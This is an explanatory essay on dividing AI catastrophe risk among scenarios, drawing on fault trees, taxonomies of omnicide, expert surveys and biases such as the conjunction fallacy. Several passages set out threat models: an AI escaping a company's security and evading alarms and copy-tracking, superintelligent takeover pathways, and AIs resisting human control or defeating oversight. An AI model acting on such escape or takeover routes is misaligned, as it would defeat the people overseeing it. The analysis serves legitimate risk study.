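Ana and Ben could divide up their whole 10% because their tables had a row for every kind of catastrophe. Real researchers can't be sure their lists are complete. Suppose one of them puts the chance of an AI takeover at 4% and the chance of all the other catastrophes she can think of at 1%. The takeover appears to account for 80% of the danger. If routes she has missed add another 3%, its share falls to 50%. Researchers need a complete list, or at least a good guess about what is missing, to say how much of the danger a famous scenario accounts for.

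Some researchers have mapped particular routes in detail, while others have looked for categories so broad that every catastrophe must fit into one.

### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one disaster, the top event, and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. The failures are joined by OR gates, where any one failure is enough, as in a disjunctive model, or by AND gates, where all of them must happen, as in a conjunctive model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of reactor safety by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

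Suppose the top event is that a dangerous AI gets out of a company's computers and keeps running. This requires both that the AI gets out and that nobody stops it, so the two conditions meet at an AND gate. The AI gets out if thieves steal it (4%) or it breaks through the company's security (6%). Nobody stops it if the alarm fails (10%) or the company can't find all the copies (20%). These probabilities are invented, but if the events are independent, they give the AI a 9.8% chance of getting out and then a 28% chance of not being stopped, so the top event has a probability of about 2.7%.

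A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that causes the top event. This tree has four.

| How the AI gets out | Why nobody stops it | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal it | The alarm fails | 0.4% |
| Thieves steal it | The company can't find all the copies | 0.8% |
| It breaks through security | The alarm fails | 0.6% |
| It breaks through security | The company can't find all the copies | 1.2% |

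*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests analysing such combinations first because they show where a system is most vulnerable. Analysing them can also reveal that different failures share a cause. If the company's security and alarm run on the same software, with a 1% chance that one flaw disables both, that flaw is a cut set by itself. It raises the total risk to 3.7%, and fixing it would remove more than a quarter of that.

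A gap in the tree can make the estimate wrong in either direction. The estimate will be too low if the analyst forgets that an employee might release the AI on purpose, and too high if she forgets that the AI also needs money to rent computers.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree whose top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. In the model, a seed AI improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. A catastrophe then occurs only if the superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and acts unsafely.

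These two conditions depend on six others, all of which must hold for this catastrophe to happen. The AI gains the advantage only if self-improvement can produce a superintelligence, people build a seed AI, and containment fails. It acts unsafely only if people fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't adopt safe goals on its own, and nothing deters it.

Further down, the tree has many OR gates. People could build a seed AI to a new design, or copy a human brain into software by scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. An attempt to make the goals safe could fail because of a wrong theory, a coding error or interference by a rival. Many of these lists end with "other", which makes them formally complete. But an "other" box doesn't identify what to look for, and people tend to give such boxes too little probability.

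Barrett and Baum were also unsure which logic gate should connect some of the boxes. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves, openness to later training, and anything else that might help. If one working measure is enough, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail, so the gate is an AND. If the AI needs all four, any single failure makes it unsafe, so the gate is an OR. They label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each version a probability.

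The choice of gate can matter more than anything else in the tree. If each of the four measures had an independent 50% chance of failing, the AND gate would give a 6% chance of failure and the OR gate a 94% chance. Even a complete list of failures would be almost useless for estimating the risk if nobody knew which ones had to happen together.

The model leaves out a lot by design. It has no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. It covers only takeovers by self-improving AI, so it omits catastrophes caused by people misusing obedient systems or by institutions slowly ceasing to need people. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the assumption, that losing control of the future is not in itself a catastrophe, so a superintelligence that took over and kept everyone comfortable forever would not count. The model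 can help someone compare the ways a takeover could happen, but not work out what share of the total danger comes from takeovers.

### Who meant to kill

Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every possible AI-driven omnicide into five categories: unintended, or intended by a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. It includes one story for each.

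| Who intended to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. |
| States | Drone fleets respond automatically to border violations, and small clashes grow into a world war. |
| Institutions | A robotics company in conflict with governments releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff. |
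| Individuals | Small groups rehearse killing everyone in simulated worlds until their plan works. |
| AI | Two AI systems take over and win a war with the help of human allies. Later they use the survivors as raw material. |

The categories are exhaustive because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and any intention must belong to an AI, a person or a group of people. Critch and Tsimerman also count an intention to kill only some people, so a war that grows until almost everyone is dead is classed under the states that fought it, even if none of them wanted that result.

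One event can fit several categories, so these lists put each scenario in the first category it matches. This prevents double counting, but it makes each category's share depend on the order of the categories. Suppose there is a 4% chance that only states intend to kill, a 3% chance that only an AI does, and a 3% chance that both do. With states first, the totals are 7% for states and 3% for AI. With AI first, they are 4% for states and 6% for AI, so the largest category changes even though the underlying probabilities are the same.

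Exhaustive categories also don't show how likely each one is. Ana and Ben could use the same taxonomy even if Ana put nearly all the probability of omnicide in the AI category and Ben spread it evenly. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, but a reader who sees five stories of similar length may still lean towards giving each a fifth of the total probability, a tendency Fox and Clemen found in their experiments.

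Critch and Tsimerman's list is complete only for omnicide. It leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, permanent dictatorship, and a collapse with many survivors.

### Pathways from hazard to harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the paper that reduced gradual disempowerment to a short sequence, takes the opposite approach and covers six commonly discussed risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The author doesn't claim the list is complete.

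Each risk gets a profile on seven dimensions:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something or by failing
- whether humans, AI or both are responsible
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on one another
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

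These answers allow 192 combinations. Even counting the answers that the author leaves open, the six risks cover only about a fifth of them. Some of the rest may be impossible, but others might contain routes that people rarely discuss.

The paper then traces a pathway for each risk from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design that somebody develops and makes available. A malicious person uses it to help create and release a disease. The release is the event, and mass illness and death are the consequence. Developers could intervene early by limiting what the tool can do, and health authorities could intervene late by making a pandemic less severe. The geopolitical pathway is much less definite. An AI race raises tension between countries, and almost any incident could then start a war, so it is hard to tell from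 the pathway which incident to prevent.

According to the paper, people who discuss sudden loss of control tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios and risk models, and usually concentrate on preventing superintelligence or giving it the right goals. This fits the comparison with Stockfish, since someone who expects to lose whatever the moves are has little reason to list them. But it means that sudden loss of control, the central scenario in the concentrated view, has been modelled in less detail than several of its rivals. The paper's own pathway comes from a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones.

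*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collects 12 concrete scenarios from earlier writing and plots them by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. They range from harms that are easy to contain to human extinction. The paper leaves out disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues consider too uncertain, and doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is.

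### Endings that need no disaster

In a failure-mode analysis, engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and trace the effects. In one version, they also rank the failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are. Sienicki and Sienicki borrow the name for a looser study of AI risk, without scores or numerical estimates. They examine misaligned AI, harmful use, failures inside organizations and competition that pushes people to use unsafe systems. Any of these could contribute to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment.

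Their most useful contribution is a way to divide the probability. Let E be the event that at least one of the three endings occurs, and let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three endings, given that C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

The first term covers futures that include a huge disaster and end badly, and the second covers those that end badly without one. Together they cover every future that ends badly, because C either happens or doesn't. The formula doesn't require any events to be independent.

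Ben's table shows why the second term matters. If he thinks a civilization-scale catastrophe is 30% likely and that humanity would then have an 80% chance of avoiding all three endings, the first term is 6%. That equals the total of his rows for the AI that kills everyone, the weapon and the combined crises. His other two rows, in which AI systems or a small group rule permanently, make up the remaining 4%. If neither outcome requires such a catastrophe first, both belong in the second term.

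Dropping that term would mean assuming that humanity can't lose its future quietly, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute. Ben's total would fall from 10% to 6%, and the share from an AI that kills everyone would rise from a tenth to a sixth. Ana's total would barely change, since the same two rows hold only 0.6% of her 10%. People who study only disasters will therefore tend to conclude that the danger comes from them.

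The first term can also mislead. Ben's 30% consists of 24% in which humanity escapes the three endings and 6% in which it doesn't. If better safeguards prevented half of the first group and a third of the second, 12% and 4% would remain. Q would fall from 80% to 75%, making catastrophes look harder to recover from, even though the overall probability of a catastrophe followed by permanent loss would fall from 6% to 4%. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging safety by Q alone.

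They also point out that a future can include both C and E without one causing the other. Humanity might recover from a terrible cyberattack and then lose control for unrelated reasons. The formula would put that future in the first term, even though preventing the cyberattack would not have prevented the loss of control.

### Completeness against detail

The omnicide taxonomy and the formula are complete because they use simple questions to divide possible futures, but they are not much help in deciding which laboratory to inspect. The biological pathway is detailed enough to suggest where to intervene, but it is one of an unknown number of pathways.

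A model that was both complete and detailed would need far more information than anyone has. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, while one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Experts at the workshop doubted that extra detail was worth adding when the data were so poor, since it could make a guess look precise.

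Jackson and colleagues also say there is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Loss of control is especially hard to map because it has no historical precedent. They conclude that many current estimates may be lower bounds, although a model that leaves out safeguards could produce an estimate that is too high.

An incomplete model can still be useful for comparing precautions. If one safeguard ranks above another in several models with different assumptions, the ranking has some value even when the models' estimates of total risk differ. The same models don't justify declaring a system safe or attributing most of the danger to one scenario.

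### Routes nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It argues that analysts can't list every way advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so they can't use ordinary risk analysis to assign probabilities to the ones they miss.

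They propose to keep moving events from the third group to the second. One team would write detailed stories of disaster, and a separate team of insurance specialists would estimate how likely each was and how much damage it would do. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive material across Atlanta.

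Writing more stories about how a catastrophe could happen would probably produce better lists, but it wouldn't show when a list is complete. If new stories kept revealing important routes, that would suggest many more were missing. If they stopped revealing new routes, there might be few left, or the writers might have overlooked the same ones because they had all read the same books.

How much the missing routes matter depends on how they end. Ana's main scenario would account for less than half of the danger only if unimagined routes added more than 8 percentage points to her total of 10% and ended differently from that scenario. If they were new ways for a superhuman AI to take control and kill everyone, the danger would be even more concentrated in her main scenario. Ben's view is also vulnerable, because a single missed scenario with a probability of 11% would make up more than half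 of his new total.

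## How researchers divide the probability, and how far to trust them

Ana's and Ben's tables are invented, but some researchers have filled in a real one. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, at organizations such as MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. They answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but most later surveys have asked for the total probability of catastrophe, or about much smaller harms.

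### The 2020 survey

Three of the five named scenarios were AI takeovers: the sudden rise of one hostile superintelligence, and Christiano's two gradual stories. The fourth was a war between humans that destroys humanity's future but would not have done so without AI, and the fifth was deliberate misuse of AI. A sixth option, "other", covered everything else.

No named scenario was clearly the most likely. The medians for all five were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were 16% for superintelligence, 16% for AIs that seek influence and then fail together, 18% for AIs that pursue easily measured goals, and 25% for "other".

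The published figures for war and misuse are inconsistent. In the main summary, the mean for every named scenario is between 15% and 18%, so these two should total at least 30%, but Clarke and Martin give 26% for the pair. This is possibly because the researchers asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means for different scenarios came from different sets of people and didn't have to add up to 100%. Clarke and Martin's figures do add up to 100%, so they may have calculated the 26% by subtracting the other scenarios from 100%.

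The separate medians also understate how worried the group was about takeover. For the three takeover scenarios, they add up to at most 37.5%, yet the median respondent gave the three a combined 50%. Many people favoured one kind of takeover and gave the others little, and a median doesn't depend on how high the answers above it are.

The takeover scenarios' share may have been even higher, because at least a few of the "other" scenarios people described were variations on the three takeover scenarios. Clarke and Martin concluded that the takeover scenarios they discuss cover between 50% and 75% of the total, probably closer to 50%. Most of the remaining "other" scenarios had no public write-up.

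Respondents had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. They may have done so without deciding that it was less plausible, because nearly all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and adding a scenario reduces another's share of the danger even if the other's own probability stays the same.

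People also tended to worry more about the dangers closest to their own work. Astral Codex Ten reports that those in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while those in technical work gave more to AI with the wrong goals. The difference was roughly 15% versus 10%, estimated from a hard-to-read graph. This may be because people learn most about the dangers they study, or because they choose to study what already worries them.

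### How a flat average can hide disagreement

If the averages for every scenario are similar, each researcher may have thought them all about equally likely, or the researchers may each have strongly favoured one scenario but disagreed about which. For example, three groups of six people could divide 100% among six options in very different ways, and the average for each option could still be about 17% in every group.

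| What the six people think | Average distance from the mean | Effective number for each person | Effective number for the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives each option 17% | 0 points | 6 | 6 |
| Each gives a different favourite 56% and the rest about 9% each | 13 points | 4 | 6 |
| Each is certain of a different option | 28 points | 1 | 6 |

In the last group, one person gives an option 100%, 83 points above the mean, and five people give it 0%, 17 points below. The average distance from the mean is (83 + 5 × 17) / 6, or 28 points. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used this figure as a benchmark for complete polarization. In their survey the distances ranged from 9 to 18 points, so the researchers disagreed a lot but had not split into camps that were each certain of one scenario.

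The distance for the superintelligence scenario was 13 points, the same as in the middle group, but the real answers were much less uniform. Everyone in the middle group gives less than 10% to five of the six options, while only 64% of survey respondents gave 10% or less to at least three. A quarter of the answers for superintelligence were 5% or lower, and a quarter were 20% or higher. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The 75 respondents therefore seem to have included some who put most of their probability on one scenario, though not all on the same one, and many others who were unsure.

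Entropy, the measure behind the effective number, separates the two sources of spread:

H(group average) = average H(individual) + disagreement.

The last term is zero if everyone gives the same answers. For the middle group, 1.79 = 1.39 + 0.40, so most of the spread comes from each person's own uncertainty. For the last group, 1.79 = 0 + 1.79, so all of it comes from disagreement.

This limits how far the survey supports the dispersed view. If one person in the last group is right, nearly all the danger lies in one scenario, and the average is flat only because nobody knows whom to believe. An outsider with no reason to trust one of them over another should still give each scenario 17%, but should expect those figures to change a great deal as evidence comes in, and should value research that could show who is right.

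Even a single respondent may spread probability evenly across scenarios out of ignorance. She may think the difficulty of controlling AI goals will decide the outcome but not know how difficult it is, so one discovery could lead her to concentrate her probability on fewer scenarios. The respondents' median confidence was 2 out of 6, so many of them were probably in a similar position.

### What later surveys add

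In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organizers didn't ask people to divide this total, but one respondent volunteered that they put the probability of extinction below 10% and that most of the worry was about disempowerment.

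They did ask which dangers deserved more effort. Of the 59 people, 43 wanted more work on humans using AI to take over, such as by setting up a permanent dictatorship, while opinion leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. This isn't a ranking by probability, because someone could think misaligned AI is most of the danger and still believe that an extra researcher would do more good in a smaller field. One critic pointed out that influential memos written for the summit had promoted human takeover as a risk, but an organizer replied that many people had probably answered before reading them.

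In a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did ask for a probability for each of 24 risks. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, and estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions.

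| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

The experts judged these five risks the most severe overall, and they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. No risk stands far above the others, so the figures seem to support the dispersed view strongly, but only for catastrophes as the study defines them. These could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to something like democracy. Humanity could survive many catastrophes of that size. The danger of such catastrophes could be spread across many scenarios, while the danger of the far rarer ones that end humanity's prospects is concentrated in a few. Saeri and colleagues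 found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes.

The 24 risks also overlap. An AI helping somebody make a biological weapon would fit both of the first two rows. The same catastrophe could also count under competition, which is more a cause of accidents than a kind of accident. The definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* split the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe among several entries, including loss of human agency, concentration of power and growing inequality, so a reader can't recover its probability from any of them.

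When the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, their choices were spread out. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, only about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random. As with the 2020 averages, this spread describes the group, and each expert could still have been convinced that his or her first choice held nearly all the danger.

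The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts about AI, used a higher threshold in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as more than 10% of the world's population dying within five years. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if it matches the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow.

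The panel also estimated AI's share of all global catastrophic risk, including pandemics and nuclear war. The median expert put it at 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some forecasters thought AI would be so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the older dangers as separate. If two countries fight a nuclear war with some help from AI, the first group may count it as an AI catastrophe and the second may not, even if they agree on the chance of war.

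LEAP's forecasters named likely routes only for a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The same order may not hold for extinction, just as car crashes kill far more people than asteroids do but are much less likely to kill everyone.

Other surveys reach more people but are less informative about scenarios. Katja Grace, who estimated how much AI thinking would serve bad goals, also leads a large survey of AI researchers, which she has run four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 edition, she and her colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The answers don't show whether respondents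 were concerned about a scenario because they thought it was likely or because it would be terrible.

The same survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that this encouraged baseless speculation. Grace answers that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern. A total probability is useful, but, as with Ana and Ben, it doesn't show what people expect to happen.

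Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, rather than giving them a list. Most did not mention an apocalypse, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* An open question can't steer people towards listed options, but it mainly records what comes to mind first. Someone can worry most about fraud this year and still give extinction a 10% chance this century.

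Surveys can also show why people disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that AI experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Either way, an average across the two groups would represent the views of very few people in them.

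### Stories that explain too well

Even a survey with perfect definitions would depend on its respondents' ability to judge probabilities. Three classic psychology experiments suggest how their answers might go wrong.

In a 1983 study of the conjunction fallacy, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

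Critics reply that people may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Other experiments by Tversky and Kahneman avoid this problem because each person saw only one of the two descriptions. Some students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the next year. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical answers were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake.

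Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. The typical answer was 0.14%. Others were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations, and they typically said 0.47%, more than three times as much. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

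Something similar seems to have happened in Grace's survey. In 2023, one group of 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group of 661 estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The second question describes one way for the first to come true, so its probability can't be higher. But the median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, and the second question also had the higher median in 2022. The means in 2023 were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, but with this many people, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

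This error favours whichever scenario has the best story. It could make AI 2027 and Kasirzadeh's account of a collapse in 2040 seem more likely than they are, since in both each event explains the next. Barak's hot mess, with no main cause, is much harder to picture and may seem less likely than it is. The multiple-stage fallacy has the opposite effect, making a story seem too unlikely.

### Branches that nobody misses

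Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested in 1978 whether people notice gaps in a fault tree. They gave students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated each branch's share of the failures and gave "all other problems" 7.8% on average.

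A second group saw the same tree without three of its branches: the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given these three a total of 39%. If the second group had noticed that they were missing, it would have added that 39% to "all other problems", bringing the category to 46.8%. It gave the category an average of only 14%. Most of the missing probability went to the branches that were still visible, including the battery, which received 43%, compared with 26% from the first group.

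Professional mechanics made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Estimates from those who saw the full tree imply that "all other problems" should have been about 44% in the shortened one. Those who saw the shortened tree put that category at 21.5%.

The experiment suggests that people will underestimate whatever a survey leaves out. In the 2020 survey, "other" received a mean probability of 25%. If the respondents had underestimated it by the same factor as the mechanics, the right figure would have been about 50%, and the share of the three named takeover scenarios would have fallen from 49% to about 33%. We can't simply apply that correction, because nobody has a complete tree of AI catastrophes to compare with. The respondents also gave "other" a higher probability than any named scenario, so they had not forgotten it.

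More charitably, the students may have trusted that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. That is sensible when an expert draws a diagram of a car, but much less so for AI, where Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose their five scenarios because people had discussed them most. If their respondents treated fame as a sign of probability, the survey partly measured how well known each scenario already was.

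### Longer lists and larger totals

In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain why probabilities change with the way people describe events. On this theory, people judge descriptions instead of the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

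The theory's main claim is that support tends to grow when people unpack a description into its parts. If A consists of A1 and A2, which can't both happen, then s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2). The parts may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or just make them more vivid.

In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. One group gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Others estimated the natural causes separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These estimates add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths.

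This could affect a survey about AI. Suppose a respondent's support for "AI takes control" is 4 and her support for "some other AI catastrophe" is 3. She will give takeover a probability of 4/7, or 57%. Now suppose the survey replaces the second option with war, misuse and a combination of crises, and her support for each is 2. Her probability for takeover drops to 4/10, or 40%, although she has learned nothing about AI. Splitting takeover into several versions instead would raise her total for takeover. The 2020 survey had three options for takeover and two for harm that people cause, so its layout probably favoured takeover a little.

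A longer list can make estimates more or less accurate. About nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the students' estimate of 73% with the longer list was closer to the truth than 58% with the shorter one. But listing specific causes also raised their estimates for unnatural deaths, which were already too high. Because we don't know how the probability is really divided among AI outcomes, we can't tell whether a longer list makes an AI survey more or less accurate.

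When experts rate each risk separately, as they did for Saeri and colleagues, their answers don't have to add up to 100%, so unpacking can inflate all of them. The probabilities of the five risks in the table above add up to 90%, and those of all 24 add up to more than 200%. The total can exceed 100% because several of these risks could occur together. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

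As a rough check, LEAP's experts gave at most a 25% chance that any AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both groups could be right only if the 24 risks nearly always occurred together. Support theory would predict such a gap when one group judges a long list of specific dangers and the other judges a single broad event, but some of the gap comes from other differences. The Delphi study counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, and it reported means, which a few very high answers can raise. Its experts also judged only their own specialties, where Saeri and colleagues suspect they may be especially worried.

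### Better ways to ask

Changing a question's format can reduce some of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question described 100 men and asked how many were in each group, only 25% did. Picturing individual men made it easier to see that one group contains the other. A survey could ask people to imagine 100 futures in which AI has destroyed humanity's potential and sort them by cause.

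The way a question is presented can also change the total. Ezra Karger and his colleagues found that it changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers probably have steadier opinions, but Scribner reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

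The division might be more stable than the total, since people can be unsure how likely a catastrophe is and still have a firm view of what would cause it. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups different lists, some with takeover split into several options and others with war or misuse split instead. If takeover kept about half the probability on every list, that would be much better evidence than any single survey. Researchers should also publish each person's full answers anonymously, so readers could see whether a flat average came from people who were unsure or people who disagreed.

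## The odds of avoiding catastrophe

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive, while most surveys cover what might destroy it. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they describe two ways each could be false. These stories of survival may turn out to be just as speculative as the stories of destruction that people often dismiss on those grounds.

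### Four survival stories

In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone ever to build an AI that could threaten humanity. The main challenge to this scenario is that AI keeps improving and may soon speed up its own improvement. Even without superintelligence, millions of AIs with roughly human ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. A shortage of training data might delay dangerous AI for decades, but Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years.

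In a cultural plateau, humanity bans AI research. A ban is difficult because countries are racing to develop AI, and one that stops alone gives up the benefits while its rivals keep creating the risk. An accident might persuade everyone to stop, but a small one may not be convincing, and a large one is less likely. Even great harm doesn't always lead to a ban. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and people still use the machines that cause it.

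In the alignment story, extremely powerful AIs exist but have no reason to destroy humanity. They don't have to be kind; an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics might be safe. But the goals of AIs will probably conflict with people's. Companies will train AI workers to help them beat other companies, AIs and people will compete for resources, and AIs may resist human control. If an indifferent AI flew off into space, companies would build another one that was more useful to them.

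In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but they don't usually try to wipe one another out. An AI might similarly want some power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that countries restrain one another partly because each can hurt the others, whereas people may have no way to hurt a much more powerful AI. They also say their challenges are reasons to lower the probability of alignment, not proof that it will fail.

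In the oversight story, some powerful AIs want to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. Every safeguard can fail, for instance because an operator is tired or a switch is faulty, and surviving for thousands of years requires almost perfect safety. People could use AI to improve the safeguards, but new dangers would sometimes outpace them. *AI Safety* (2024), an earlier paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, compares this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where disaster follows the first time Superman falls behind, even if he is usually ahead.

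### Multiplying four failures

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. If T, C, A and O stand for the failure of the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, the probability that AI destroys humanity is

P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T and C) × P(O | T and C and A).

They apply the formula to five imaginary people. The first four rows give the probability that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

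| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AI destroys humanity | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 0.4788 | 0.6561 |

The alignment fan gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, so there is a 90% chance that it fails to happen. A ban then fails 80% of the time, so the chance that both fail is 72%. Alignment fails in half of those cases, which leaves 36%, and oversight fails in 60% of the cases that remain, so the chance that all four fail is 21.6%.

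The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist's probability of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, but the two probabilities are 99.99% and 34.39%, so it is only about three times higher. Ranges also widen when the layers are combined. Somebody who gives every layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working should put the risk of destruction between about 32% and 81%. Cappelen and colleagues give the lower figure as 24%, which would require each layer to have a 30% chance of working.

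The five people are only illustrations, but Cappelen and colleagues do conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. To keep the total risk at or below 5%, someone who is 80% sure of a plateau must also be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if there is no plateau. That much confidence could be justified, so the conclusion depends on how convincing the challenges to each story are.

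### Small risks over a long time

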